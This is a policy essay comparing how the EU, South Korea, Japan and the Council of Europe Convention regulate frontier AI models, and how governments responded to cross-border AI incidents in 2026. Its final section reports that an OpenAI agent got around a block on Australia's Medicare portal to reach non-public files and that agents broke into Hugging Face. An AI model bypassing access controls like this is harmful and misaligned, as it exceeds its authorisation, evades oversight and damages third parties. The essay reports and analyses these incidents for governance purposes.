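Suppose a company in California trains a model in 2026 and wants to sell it in Europe. The first question under the Act is whether this is a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model. The definition, which Schwab and colleagues quote, covers a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many other products. The model behind a chatbot easily qualifies, but one that only reads X-rays does not.

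The next question is whether the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. The law presumes that it does if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). With 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the Californian model comes to

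6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is more than twice the threshold.

The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, so the notice may be due before training ends. The company can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can send the Commission an alert by simple majority. Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that such an alert can lead to a designation, based on criteria such as the size of the training dataset and the number of registered users.

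Every GPAI provider must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there before it sells the model, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

Because its model poses systemic risk, the Californian company has four more duties under Article 55 of the Act:

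- evaluate the model, including through red-teaming
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office
- protect the model and the equipment it runs on from attackers.

The risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights and loss of control over the model. Publishing the weights would not release the company from these duties. Open-source developers are exempt from some documentation rules, but not if their model poses systemic risk.

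The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). Until then, the company's older models may legally have less documentation than its new one.

### The Code of Practice

The instruction to "assess and mitigate systemic risks" is imprecise. The EU made it more specific through the GPAI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted after consulting companies, researchers and civil society groups. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and contains the EU's request for a safety framework.

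Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act binds companies whether or not they sign. Following the Code gives signatories an accepted way to show compliance, and the Commission promises them less paperwork and more legal certainty. Companies that do not sign have to demonstrate compliance in some other way.

Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. A separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content has more than 180 signatories, but that figure does not measure support for the rules on frontier models.

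Kaminski and Selbst call the AI Act a "legal exoskeleton", with hard law around a softer body of technical standards. They are describing the whole Act, but the image also suits the GPAI rules. On Abbott and colleagues' scale, these rules score high on obligation and delegation, but much of their precision comes from a document that no company has to sign. This arrangement lets the EU update technical details quickly and gives companies a chance to influence what their legal duties mean in practice.

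### What the Commission can demand

If the Commission suspects that the Californian company has neglected its duties, it can start by asking for documents and information under Article 91. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so under Article 92. Article 93 lets it require the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

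The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, specifies how evaluations work. The Commission can ask for access to a model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, and can inspect and change the system's state during testing. This access can go beyond what the company gives its own employees. The Commission can also require the company to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, so that the company cannot learn the tests. The British and American institutes, by contrast, have had to negotiate their access with developers.

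The same regulation sets out the procedure for imposing fines. The Commission opens proceedings, sends the company its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply. The company can see the evidence, though some confidential documents are open only to its outside advisers. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. In an urgent case that threatens serious harm, it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings.

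Article 101 limits a fine to €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The €15 million limit matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can fine a company that breaches its duties, ignores a request or answers it misleadingly, refuses access to a model, or disobeys an order to reduce a risk. The fines of up to 7% of turnover cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* apply to AI practices that the Act prohibits, not to breaches of the GPAI rules.

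### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission first used these powers in late August, when it sent formal requests for information to developers in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which is probably too late, since Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported them on 26 August.

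Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and how they monitor the use of their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Most of the companies were therefore asked about copyright and transparency rather than catastrophic risk.

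The Commission then turned to particular incidents. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Both companies had told the Commission before the disclosure, and both voluntarily handed over documents. Constantin (2026), relaying a Euronews report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, writes that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. The scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October.

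In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has announced no fine under the GPAI rules and has not publicly ordered any model off the market.

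This is a modest record, but the powers were only four months old. It shows that the Commission can get answers from companies that would rather provide documents on their own terms. The Commission has declined to give details of what it learned, so the record does not show whether the answers made any model safer.

The AI Office may also have too few people. Pisonero Hernández reported in June that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. The Commission announced 38 more posts at the end of July, but The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* put the total at around 125 in October. The totals may count different staff. On either count, a few dozen safety specialists must supervise companies that release new models every few months. The Commission is building its own secure environments for testing models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026),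 and has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser.

### Do the rules cover a model that is still in testing?

The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic may depend on the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, because the July break-ins happened during tests. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, have warned that the current rules leave Europeans unprotected during this phase.

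The Commission rejects this reading. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told AFP that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. Article 55 partly supports him, because it requires developers to assess and reduce the systemic risks that may come from developing a model, as well as from selling it. Bloomberg's sources similarly suggested that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

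The Commission's position is strongest if the model that escaped was already on sale in Europe. Its developer then had Article 55 duties for that model and could not easily describe a test of it as research before release. If the developer instead lost control of an unreleased successor, its lawyers could reply that the Act did not yet apply to that model. The Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether the incidents affected organisations in the EU, and their answers could help it show a risk to the internal market. The courts may eventually have to decide whether the Act covers unreleased models. Until they do, the Commission's authority is least certain before release, which may be the most dangerous period in a model's development.

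### What national authorities do, and what the Omnibus delayed

The member states kept some powers. National authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, meaning the finished products that people use. The AI Office supervises only some systems, including those that a developer builds on its own model and those inside very large online platforms and search engines. The Act does not cover military uses or national security. Each government has to appoint and fund its own authorities, so a country can weaken enforcement at home by hiring too few people.

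A product can fall under both levels of supervision. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent built on another company's GPAI model creates two objects of regulation. If a German firm uses the Californian model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, the American company has duties for the model, and the German firm has separate duties for the tool, which is a "high-risk" system.

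The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, delayed the duties for high-risk systems but not the start of enforcement for GPAI models. The dates below come from PubAffairs Bruxelles and Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

| Rules | Main supervisor | Effect of the Omnibus | Current dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | AI Office | No delay | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026; older models by 2 August 2027 |
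| High-risk systems, such as recruitment tools | Mostly national authorities | Delayed | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | Mostly national authorities | Delayed | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material | Divided between the AI Office and national authorities | New | 2 December 2026 |

Headlines saying that the EU has postponed its AI Act are therefore right about the recruitment tool but wrong about the model underneath it. The Omnibus also shows that the EU's governments have kept control of the Commission's mandate. Together with the Parliament, they can pass legislation to delay or weaken the Commission's tasks, but no single government can exempt its own companies.

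### How far the EU example carries

The EU's 27 member states have given a common authority, the European Commission, binding power over frontier models in their shared market, which shows that sovereign states can delegate such power for this technology. American developers have signed the EU's code, reported incidents to the Commission and answered its questions, although their own government opposes this kind of regulation. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights, a power that some critics of an international regulator consider unrealistic.

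But the AI Act relies on authority the EU already had. EU members had spent decades building a single market, a common executive and courts whose rulings national governments generally obey. A new global body would have none of these. It could use its members' market power if they agreed to ban any model that failed its tests. That would depend on each member enforcing even the bans it had voted against, at a cost to its own businesses, and no court could compel it to do so.

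The EU's members also gave up less than the United States or China would. Schwab and colleagues count no frontier developer in the EU. They treat France as borderline because Mistral's models fall below the computing threshold California uses to define a frontier model. The Commission's powers over frontier AI therefore apply mainly to foreign companies. A European government that accepts those powers gains influence over OpenAI and risks little at home, while Washington would be giving up authority over its own most valuable companies. The EU example is better evidence of what countries that import AI might do together than of what the two main producers would accept.

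The policy analyst Anton Leicht doubts that even the European arrangement will hold. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his argument, the EU has repeatedly delayed implementing the Act, and enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. He also argues that rules on foreign technology companies used to work partly because few people outside the industry paid attention to them, which is no longer true of AI rules. He concludes that countries without a frontier developer should focus on how people and companies use AI models.

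The point about delay is weaker than it looks. The Omnibus postponed most of the rules on high-risk uses, which resemble the regulation Leicht recommends, but the Commission's powers over models began on schedule.

His point about politics is much stronger. When the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. A large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic could provoke tariffs on European cars or wine, and governments whose exporters suffered would press the Commission to settle. The researchers and campaigners who urged the Commission to use its powers early understood this risk. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations involved, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

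The United States can also interfere without threatening anyone. After the American export controls in June, the EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos, and an EU official admitted to AFP that this could happen again. The Commission's powers to compel access began only in August, and they would not fully solve the problem. If American law forbade Anthropic to share a model and EU law required it, the Commission could fine the company for complying with American law, but the Commission's experts still could not examine the model.

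The Commission is in a better position when a developer wants to keep selling in Europe and its government does not intervene. Most models on the European market come from developers in this situation, and the EU can exercise its powers effectively over them. The planned proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would test whether the Commission will use those powers when the developer is American, the legal basis is disputed and the White House is likely to object.

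## How countries change shared rules at home

The AI Act applies with the same wording in all 27 EU countries because the EU passed it as a regulation. Few shared rules on AI work this way. A government that signs a declaration, joins a treaty or borrows another country's statute still has to write its own law, and its legislators and officials can change the rule as they write it. Some of these changes break a promise, but many do not, because the shared text was voluntary or left the point open.

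The table lists the main kinds of change. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, such as a hospital or a bank.

| Change | Effect on the rule | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower scope | Fewer companies or uses fall under it | South Korea's ministry took deployers out of the group with duties |
| Different threshold | It starts to apply to larger or smaller models | South Korea's compute threshold is ten times the EU's |
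| Security exemption | Military or intelligence uses fall outside it | Parties to the Council of Europe Convention may leave out national security |
| Binding duty turned into guidance | Officials request what the shared text required | No clear case for frontier AI; Japan comes closest, but it started from a voluntary code |
| Later start | Duties or penalties begin later | South Korea is delaying fines for at least a year |
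| Duty moved along the supply chain | A different company has to do the work | South Korea moved duties from deployers to developers |
| Added requirement | Companies must do more than the shared text asks | Italy's 2025 AI law adds a crime of spreading harmful deepfakes to the EU's rules |

### South Korea's Act and its decree

South Korea enacted its AI Framework Act in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) describes how the country modelled the Act on the EU's AI Act but made it less strict. South Korea had no obligation to follow the EU, so the case began as diffusion. The drafters also borrowed the term "high-impact AI" from a Canadian bill, which lapsed about two weeks before the Korean Act became law.

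South Korea's National Assembly merged 19 bills into one and passed it in December 2024. The chair of its judiciary committee argued for passing the Act first and fixing any gaps later, so much of the detail fell to the Ministry of Science and ICT. According to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the Act lists ten fields in which AI can count as high-impact, including health care, hiring and loans, and lets the government add others by presidential decree.

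The safety duties for frontier models depend even more on the decree. The Act imposes them on models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, which the Enforcement Decree sets at 10²⁶ FLOP. The president signed the decree on 21 January 2026, one day before the Act took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026). Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that a company whose model exceeds the threshold may have to run a risk management plan, protect users throughout the system's life and report on what it has done.

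The invented Californian model, which took 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, would trigger systemic-risk duties in the EU but no frontier safety duties in South Korea. To reach the Korean threshold with the same amount of training text, it would need about 830 billion parameters instead of 200 billion.

South Korea's ministry cited the American 10²⁶ standard when it explained its choice of threshold. The country thus took its threshold from the United States, though the structure of its Act came largely from the European Union.

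A ministerial notice also affects the scope. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft that combined the compute threshold with risk-based criteria. If a model has to meet both, the ministry can leave out some of the largest models without amending the Act or the decree.

The enforcement decree for South Korea's AI Basic Act determines which developers have safety duties at all. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes the decree and the ministry's guidelines together as interpretive rather than legally binding, but that description fits only the guidelines. The government can also change the decree quickly. The ministry needed more than four years to get an AI law through the Assembly. In May 2026 it proposed amendments to the decree and planned to bring them into force two months later, according to The Asia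 Business Daily's *Amendment to AI Framework Act Enforcement Decree Prepared*. Those amendments dealt with other matters, but the government could change the compute threshold in the same way.

| | European Union | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP; the Commission can also designate models below it | 10²⁶ FLOP, with further risk criteria in the draft notice |
| Who can change the number | The Commission, unless Parliament or the member states' ministers object | The government, by presidential decree |
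| Maximum fine for a frontier developer | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 30 million won, about $20,000 |
| Other sanctions | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The ministry can order a correction or a suspension |
| When fines can start | August 2026 | After a grace period of at least a year from January 2026 |

For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum EU fine is more than 30,000 times the Korean one. Breaching the Korean safety duty may also not lead directly to a fine. IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* lists three grounds for fines: failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a local representative and disobeying an order from the minister. A developer that skipped its risk assessment would therefore probably receive an order first, and a fine only if it ignored the order.

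A fine of $20,000 is trivial for a frontier developer, but a suspension order could take away its Korean customers. The ministry can also reach foreign companies. According to Eichen, those above certain limits, such as a million daily users in Korea, must appoint a representative there. How strong the Korean regime is therefore depends on whether the ministry would suspend a popular American service over a missing safety plan.

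### Who has to protect whom

The ministry made a larger change to the rules on high-impact AI. The EU gives separate duties to the company that provides a system and the organisation that deploys it. The Korean Act has a single category, the "AI business operator", and left the ministry to decide who has which duties.

Suppose a hospital buys a tool that helps doctors decide which patients need urgent treatment. Under the EU Act, the developer and the hospital both have duties, and the rules exist to protect the patients. The Korean ministry reinterpreted its Act so that the hospital became a "user" whom the developer must protect, which left patients largely without protection under the Act. Park finds that only one provision still protects people affected by a system, the assessment of the system's impact on their rights, and Cooley notes that operators need only "make efforts" to carry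 out this assessment.

Park objects that "AI does not read contracts to decide whom to affect." The developer now has to protect a hospital that may understand the risks better than the developer does and decides how its doctors use the tool. Park traces the mistake partly to the ministry's past as a telecoms regulator. Telephone companies have power over their customers, including business customers, so rules that protect users make sense in telecoms.

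Park also accuses the ministry of choosing a broad law to extend its own authority. His account of its motives deserves some caution because he took part in the dispute. In 2021 he advised against copying the EU, and he later led the drafting of a proposal that became a prototype for the government's plan to amend the Act. But anyone can check his comparison of the legal texts. The presidential council on AI has since told the ministry to prepare amendments, so the change may not last.

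South Korea moved these duties in an unusual direction. Schwab and colleagues find that AI middle powers mostly place duties on deployers, online platforms and companies that existing regulators already supervise. A bank regulator can easily add AI to its inspections, but the developer of the bank's model may be on another continent.

### Japan's guidance without penalties

Japan helped write the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI, and in April 2024 two Japanese ministries drew on it in their guidelines for business. In 2025 Japan adopted an AI law, which Park describes as soft law that relies on government guidance, cooperation and international norms instead of penalties. Under this law, the government can investigate cases in which AI harms people's rights and then advise companies on what to do, but it cannot fine them.

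Japanese companies have often treated such advice as an order. In 1965 the trade ministry advised steelmakers to cut production. The advice had no legal force, and Sumitomo Metal refused. The ministry then threatened to limit the company's imports of the coking coal it needed to make steel, and Sumitomo gave in.

Japan's parliament limited the practice known in law as administrative guidance in 1993. Officials who give such guidance must now rely on voluntary cooperation and may not punish anyone for declining. A company with licences to renew or public contracts to win may still prefer to agree.

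It is unclear whether this works on frontier developers. In October 2025 the Japanese government asked OpenAI to keep its video generator, Sora 2, from infringing the copyright in anime and games. OpenAI had promised rights holders more control a few days earlier, and American film studios were complaining too, so the request may have made little difference. A foreign developer also needs less from Japanese ministries than a steelmaker did in 1965.

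On Abbott and colleagues' scale of obligation, the Korean Act would rank far above Japanese guidance. But a domestic company might take an informal call from its ministry more seriously than a $20,000 fine. This makes Japan's approach hard to assess from abroad, because a foreign regulator can read the guidelines but cannot easily find out which requests officials made or which ones companies felt free to refuse.

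### Variation that a treaty allows

The Council of Europe Convention, which too few states have ratified for it to enter into force, explicitly allows national differences. Its duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each government must address the risks in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures".

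Two governments could therefore treat the same developer very differently and both comply with the treaty. One could pass a law that requires the developer to assess risks and gives people a way to complain, while the other could publish guidance and encourage the developer to follow it. This flexibility came out of negotiations in which the United States pressed for a treaty focused on public bodies and the EU wanted it to cover companies as well.

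The Convention gives governments even more freedom on security. It does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law. For example, a government that uses a frontier model to analyse intercepted messages for national security could leave that use outside the Convention.

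Research and development on systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exception might cover a model that escaped from a test and broke into a hospital's computers, but it would be harder to apply to one that escaped and had not yet harmed anyone.

Countries' different approaches to private companies are easier to see under the Convention than South Korea's changes were. Each government must declare which approach it has chosen and later report to the other parties on what it has done. Researchers can compare these declarations, whereas the Korean hospital's change of status appeared in guidelines that few foreigners would read.

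Switzerland shows how a country can adapt the Convention without a general AI law. Its government plans to draft a bill by the end of 2026 to implement the Convention. According to Park, the government wants to change the law sector by sector where possible and keep general rules for areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. This approach could give Swiss patients good protection if the health rules cover AI well. It is less suited to a frontier model used in every sector, because no single sector's regulator is responsible for such a model.

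### Selective alignment and its alternatives

A government can also decide which foreign rules to follow according to what it needs from other countries. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, examines three "technological swing states", countries with real technical capacity that avoid committing fully to the United States or China. Because outsiders cannot easily see inside an AI model, they rely on certificates, audits and disclosures. Tran argues that these countries gain influence by supplying such checks or helping shape the rules that govern them.

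Only Singapore follows what Tran calls selective alignment. It cooperates with the United States, China and the EU on particular tasks without joining any side's whole programme. Its own framework, first published in 2019, combines OECD ethical principles, ISO technical standards and South-East Asian data protection rules. Singapore can do this fairly cheaply because its strengths lie in data centres, cybersecurity and certification, and revising a certification scheme when a partnership goes wrong costs less than moving a chip factory.

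South Korea has chip factories to protect, and Tran describes its strategy as delay and hedging. More than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024, while its security depends on the United States. When the United States restricted exports of chip-making equipment to China, South Korea obtained waivers for Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants there. It secured an exemption from another country's rule instead of rewriting a shared one, and in 2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might withdraw the exemption.

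Tran calls India's approach "normative intermediation", meaning that India tries to change what the shared rules are about before they reach national law. A government that gets its own priorities into the shared text has less to change at home. As G20 president in 2023, India moved the discussion from risk and security towards development and inclusion. The New Delhi declaration of February 2026, on sharing the benefits of AI, fits this pattern.

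Tran uses network theory to describe these countries' positions, not to measure their influence, and does not claim that the three governments planned the strategies described. Tran presents South Korea's AI Act as a source of autonomy and international credibility, but Park's history of the Act gives more weight to domestic politics, including competition between ministries and pressure from human rights groups. Rivalry between great powers does not explain why hospitals became protected users under the Act.

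Foreign pressure had some effect. Park reports that the South Korean government carefully considered American technology companies' views because of the alliance, possible trade disputes and its need for access to their technology. The companies' trade association asked the ministry not to require outside certification and to apply the high-impact duties to finished systems instead of models.

### How closely national strategies follow regional ones

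These cases show how individual countries changed rules, but not how common such changes are. Faveri and Bhasin provide some broader evidence in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026). They searched for AI strategies in 205 countries and territories and found them in 95. After excluding documents that were not public or not in English, they compared 74 national strategies with the regional strategies of the African Union, the EU and the Nordic-Baltic countries.

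Faveri and Bhasin first read the strategies to build a list of recurring goals, approaches and principles. They then reread each strategy and scored each item on the list 1 if it was present or 0 if it was absent. Spain's plan, for example, got a 1 for supporting national research because it mentions training grants and new university courses. Finally, they grouped the scores by year and compared the countries in each region with the regional text.

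National strategies were most alike in their broad aims. Of the 74 strategies, 71 supported research and 68 called for ethical AI, but only 23 made human rights a goal. Fewer than 30 focused on laws and regulation.

African countries matched their regional strategy most closely, with only two of their national goals missing from the African Union's text. EU countries agreed with the European Commission on economic goals and regulation. They gave less attention to diversity and inclusion than the Commission did, but mentioned human rights and national security more often. The Nordic-Baltic countries shared ethical principles but only five goals with their regional strategy, which Faveri and Bhasin regard as more of a declaration of values than a working plan.

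The closest match therefore appeared in a region whose strategy is not binding. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that governments with few AI specialists used the African Union's text as a template. If so, the match reflects a shortage of specialists more than agreement, and national strategies may diverge from the regional one as governments hire more of them. The weak Nordic-Baltic match suggests that a vague shared text gives governments little to copy.

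The scores do not show which text came first. The EU document in the comparison dates from 2025, while national strategies appeared most often in 2019. Strategies published before the EU document cannot have copied it, but the Commission may have drawn on them. A passing mention of ethics also gets the same score of 1 as a whole chapter.

Above all, strategies set out what a government hopes to do. They are not rules for frontier models, so a country could match its regional strategy on every point without requiring developers to run any tests. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that future work add AI safety frameworks to the list of items.

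### Useful adaptation or an empty label

Governments have good reasons to adapt shared rules, because countries differ in their courts, regulators and existing laws, and in which harms matter most. Park argues that a single set of AI duties for every sector tends to duplicate older rules, because the risks of a medical device have little in common with those of a loan decision. A country with few technical staff may also do better with a short rule it can enforce than with a full copy of the EU's rules.

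This argument is weaker for frontier models. A model that can help someone make a dangerous virus has the same ability in Seoul as in Paris. Local conditions can justify a different regulator, tests in Korean or another reporting procedure, but they do not explain why the safety duties should start at ten times as much computation as in the EU. Compliance cost is a better reason for the higher threshold. The ministry wanted to limit the burden on companies, and developers that already prepare for California's 10²⁶ rule can use the same cut-off.

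Countries with different thresholds could also learn from each other. If models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP caused serious incidents, South Korea would have evidence that its threshold was too high. If years of EU reports on those models revealed few problems, the EU could raise its own threshold. But the Korean safety duties do not require reports on models in that range, and the Commission does not publish most of the reports it receives. Neither side can learn much from the other's choice unless they share the results.

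The opposite view is that governments keep an impressive label but drop the duty behind it. Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that officials called the Korean Act's frontier safety duties a world first when the Act took effect. The EU's duties had already applied for five months, so the claim holds only because the EU is not a country. Min wrote in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* that many observers had expected the decree to echo the EU's approach. Lee (2025) reported in *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope* that others called the result "effectively unregulated". Jinbonet (2025), a Korean digital rights group, criticised the narrow scope, low penalties, defence exemption and lack of banned uses.

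Korean startups complained that the same law was too burdensome. The two groups of critics were mostly talking about different duties, so criticism from both sides does not show that the government found the right balance. For example, a startup may struggle with labelling rules that cost a frontier developer almost nothing.

One practical way to judge a national version is by what it requires a real company to do differently. South Korea requires developers above its threshold to have a plan for managing risks and to report on it to the government. This is a substantive requirement, since most governments outside the EU have no right to such reports. These duties don't apply to a developer just below the threshold, however dangerous its model may be.

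When someone loses a duty, it also helps to ask who took it over. The Korean developer took over duties from the hospital but cannot see what happens on the wards, so patients have probably lost protection. A party to the Convention that chooses "other appropriate measures" should be able to name those measures and the official responsible.

Delays are easier to defend when they have an end date. The EU's Omnibus gives exact dates for the rules it postponed. South Korea has promised "at least" a year without fines, so the ministry can extend the delay without admitting a change of policy. The country's human rights commission warned parliament in 2025 about postponing enforcement.

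The penalty should also reflect the cost of complying. If a proper risk assessment cost $2 million, a maximum fine of $20,000 would give a developer almost no reason to carry one out.

By these tests, South Korea's frontier rule is a narrow but real duty with a very weak fine. The country's rules on high-impact AI were weakened more, because the ministry changed whom they protect. The Convention's flexibility is easier to justify, because governments agreed to it openly and must declare how they will use it. But those declarations will be useful only if other governments are willing to question a party whose "appropriate measures" consist only of advice on a web page.

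## What happened when AI incidents crossed borders in 2026

In 2026, AI agents from several developers broke into computers they weren't authorised to use, including some in other countries. Governments could have warned one another through the network of evaluation institutes or through ordinary diplomatic and cybersecurity contacts. But in the best-documented case, the Australian government learned of the breach from an email the company chose to send.

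### An email to a public inbox

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine requested data from the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. The portal blocked the request, but the agent found a way around the block and reached non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found the agent had obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, with no evidence that it saw patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact relatively minor.

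In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company whose platform AI developers use to share models and data. OpenAI then reviewed its earlier test and training runs and discovered the Medicare breach. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. The company did not write to Australia until 10 September.

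It used an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for security tip-offs from the public. The agency's *Report a cyber security system risk* tells readers to report actual cyberattacks to the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), an intelligence agency. Services Australia staff saw the message about 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, told the ASD and took the portal offline that evening. They rated the impact as low, and the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of the breach until 19 September.

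A minister's staff worried that OpenAI would disclose the breach first. The agency's security chief planned to ask the company not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September while in New York for the UN General Assembly.

OpenAI had better ways to reach ministers. Marles had met its chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised for the delay. He said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He also said they had wanted to establish more of the facts first, according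 to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have found the breach without the email.

A reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay. OpenAI sent the email 84 days after the breach. For up to 55 of those days, it did not know what its agent had done, and it then took at least 29 days to write. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have shortened the delay by about 26 days. Removing the rest would have required better monitoring. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors training in real time, which had let it alert New South Wales to a later breach within 48 hours.

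### Who had a duty to tell Australia

No law clearly required OpenAI to tell the Australian government. According to a briefing for the responsible minister, the breach had no regulatory implications, and Kwon called the company's disclosures voluntary. The table lists the nearest reporting laws, based on the consultancy Protiviti (2026) for Australia and *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) for the United States and the EU.

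| Law | What a company must report | Why it did not help Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024 | A ransom or extortion payment, within 72 hours | Nobody had demanded or paid a ransom |
| US federal law | No clear duty to report an agent's breakout | No duty applied |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident, within 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No known breakout clearly meets the definition, and reports go to the state |
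| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Essentially the same kind of incident, within 72 hours | Both take effect in 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident, without undue delay | Reports go to the AI Office in Brussels |

Even if one of the foreign laws had applied, officials in Sacramento or Brussels would have had to decide whether to tell Canberra.

Criminal law did not help either. The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, which is difficult to show when the company did not know what its agent was doing.

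No international channel is known to have played a part. Up to 19 September, the correspondence that Information Age describes involves only OpenAI and Australian bodies, not the American or British evaluation institutes, which belong to the same network as Australia's. The published accounts do not show whether the US government knew of the breach before Albanese's announcement, or whether Australia warned other countries once it knew. OpenAI did most of the notifying, and by the October hearing it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

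### Hugging Face and the British tests

The Hugging Face breach became known faster, partly because the victim noticed it. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, citing people familiar with the investigation, reports that the threat was over and the FBI had received an alert well before OpenAI noticed. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. OpenAI published a technical report and let METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, investigate independently.

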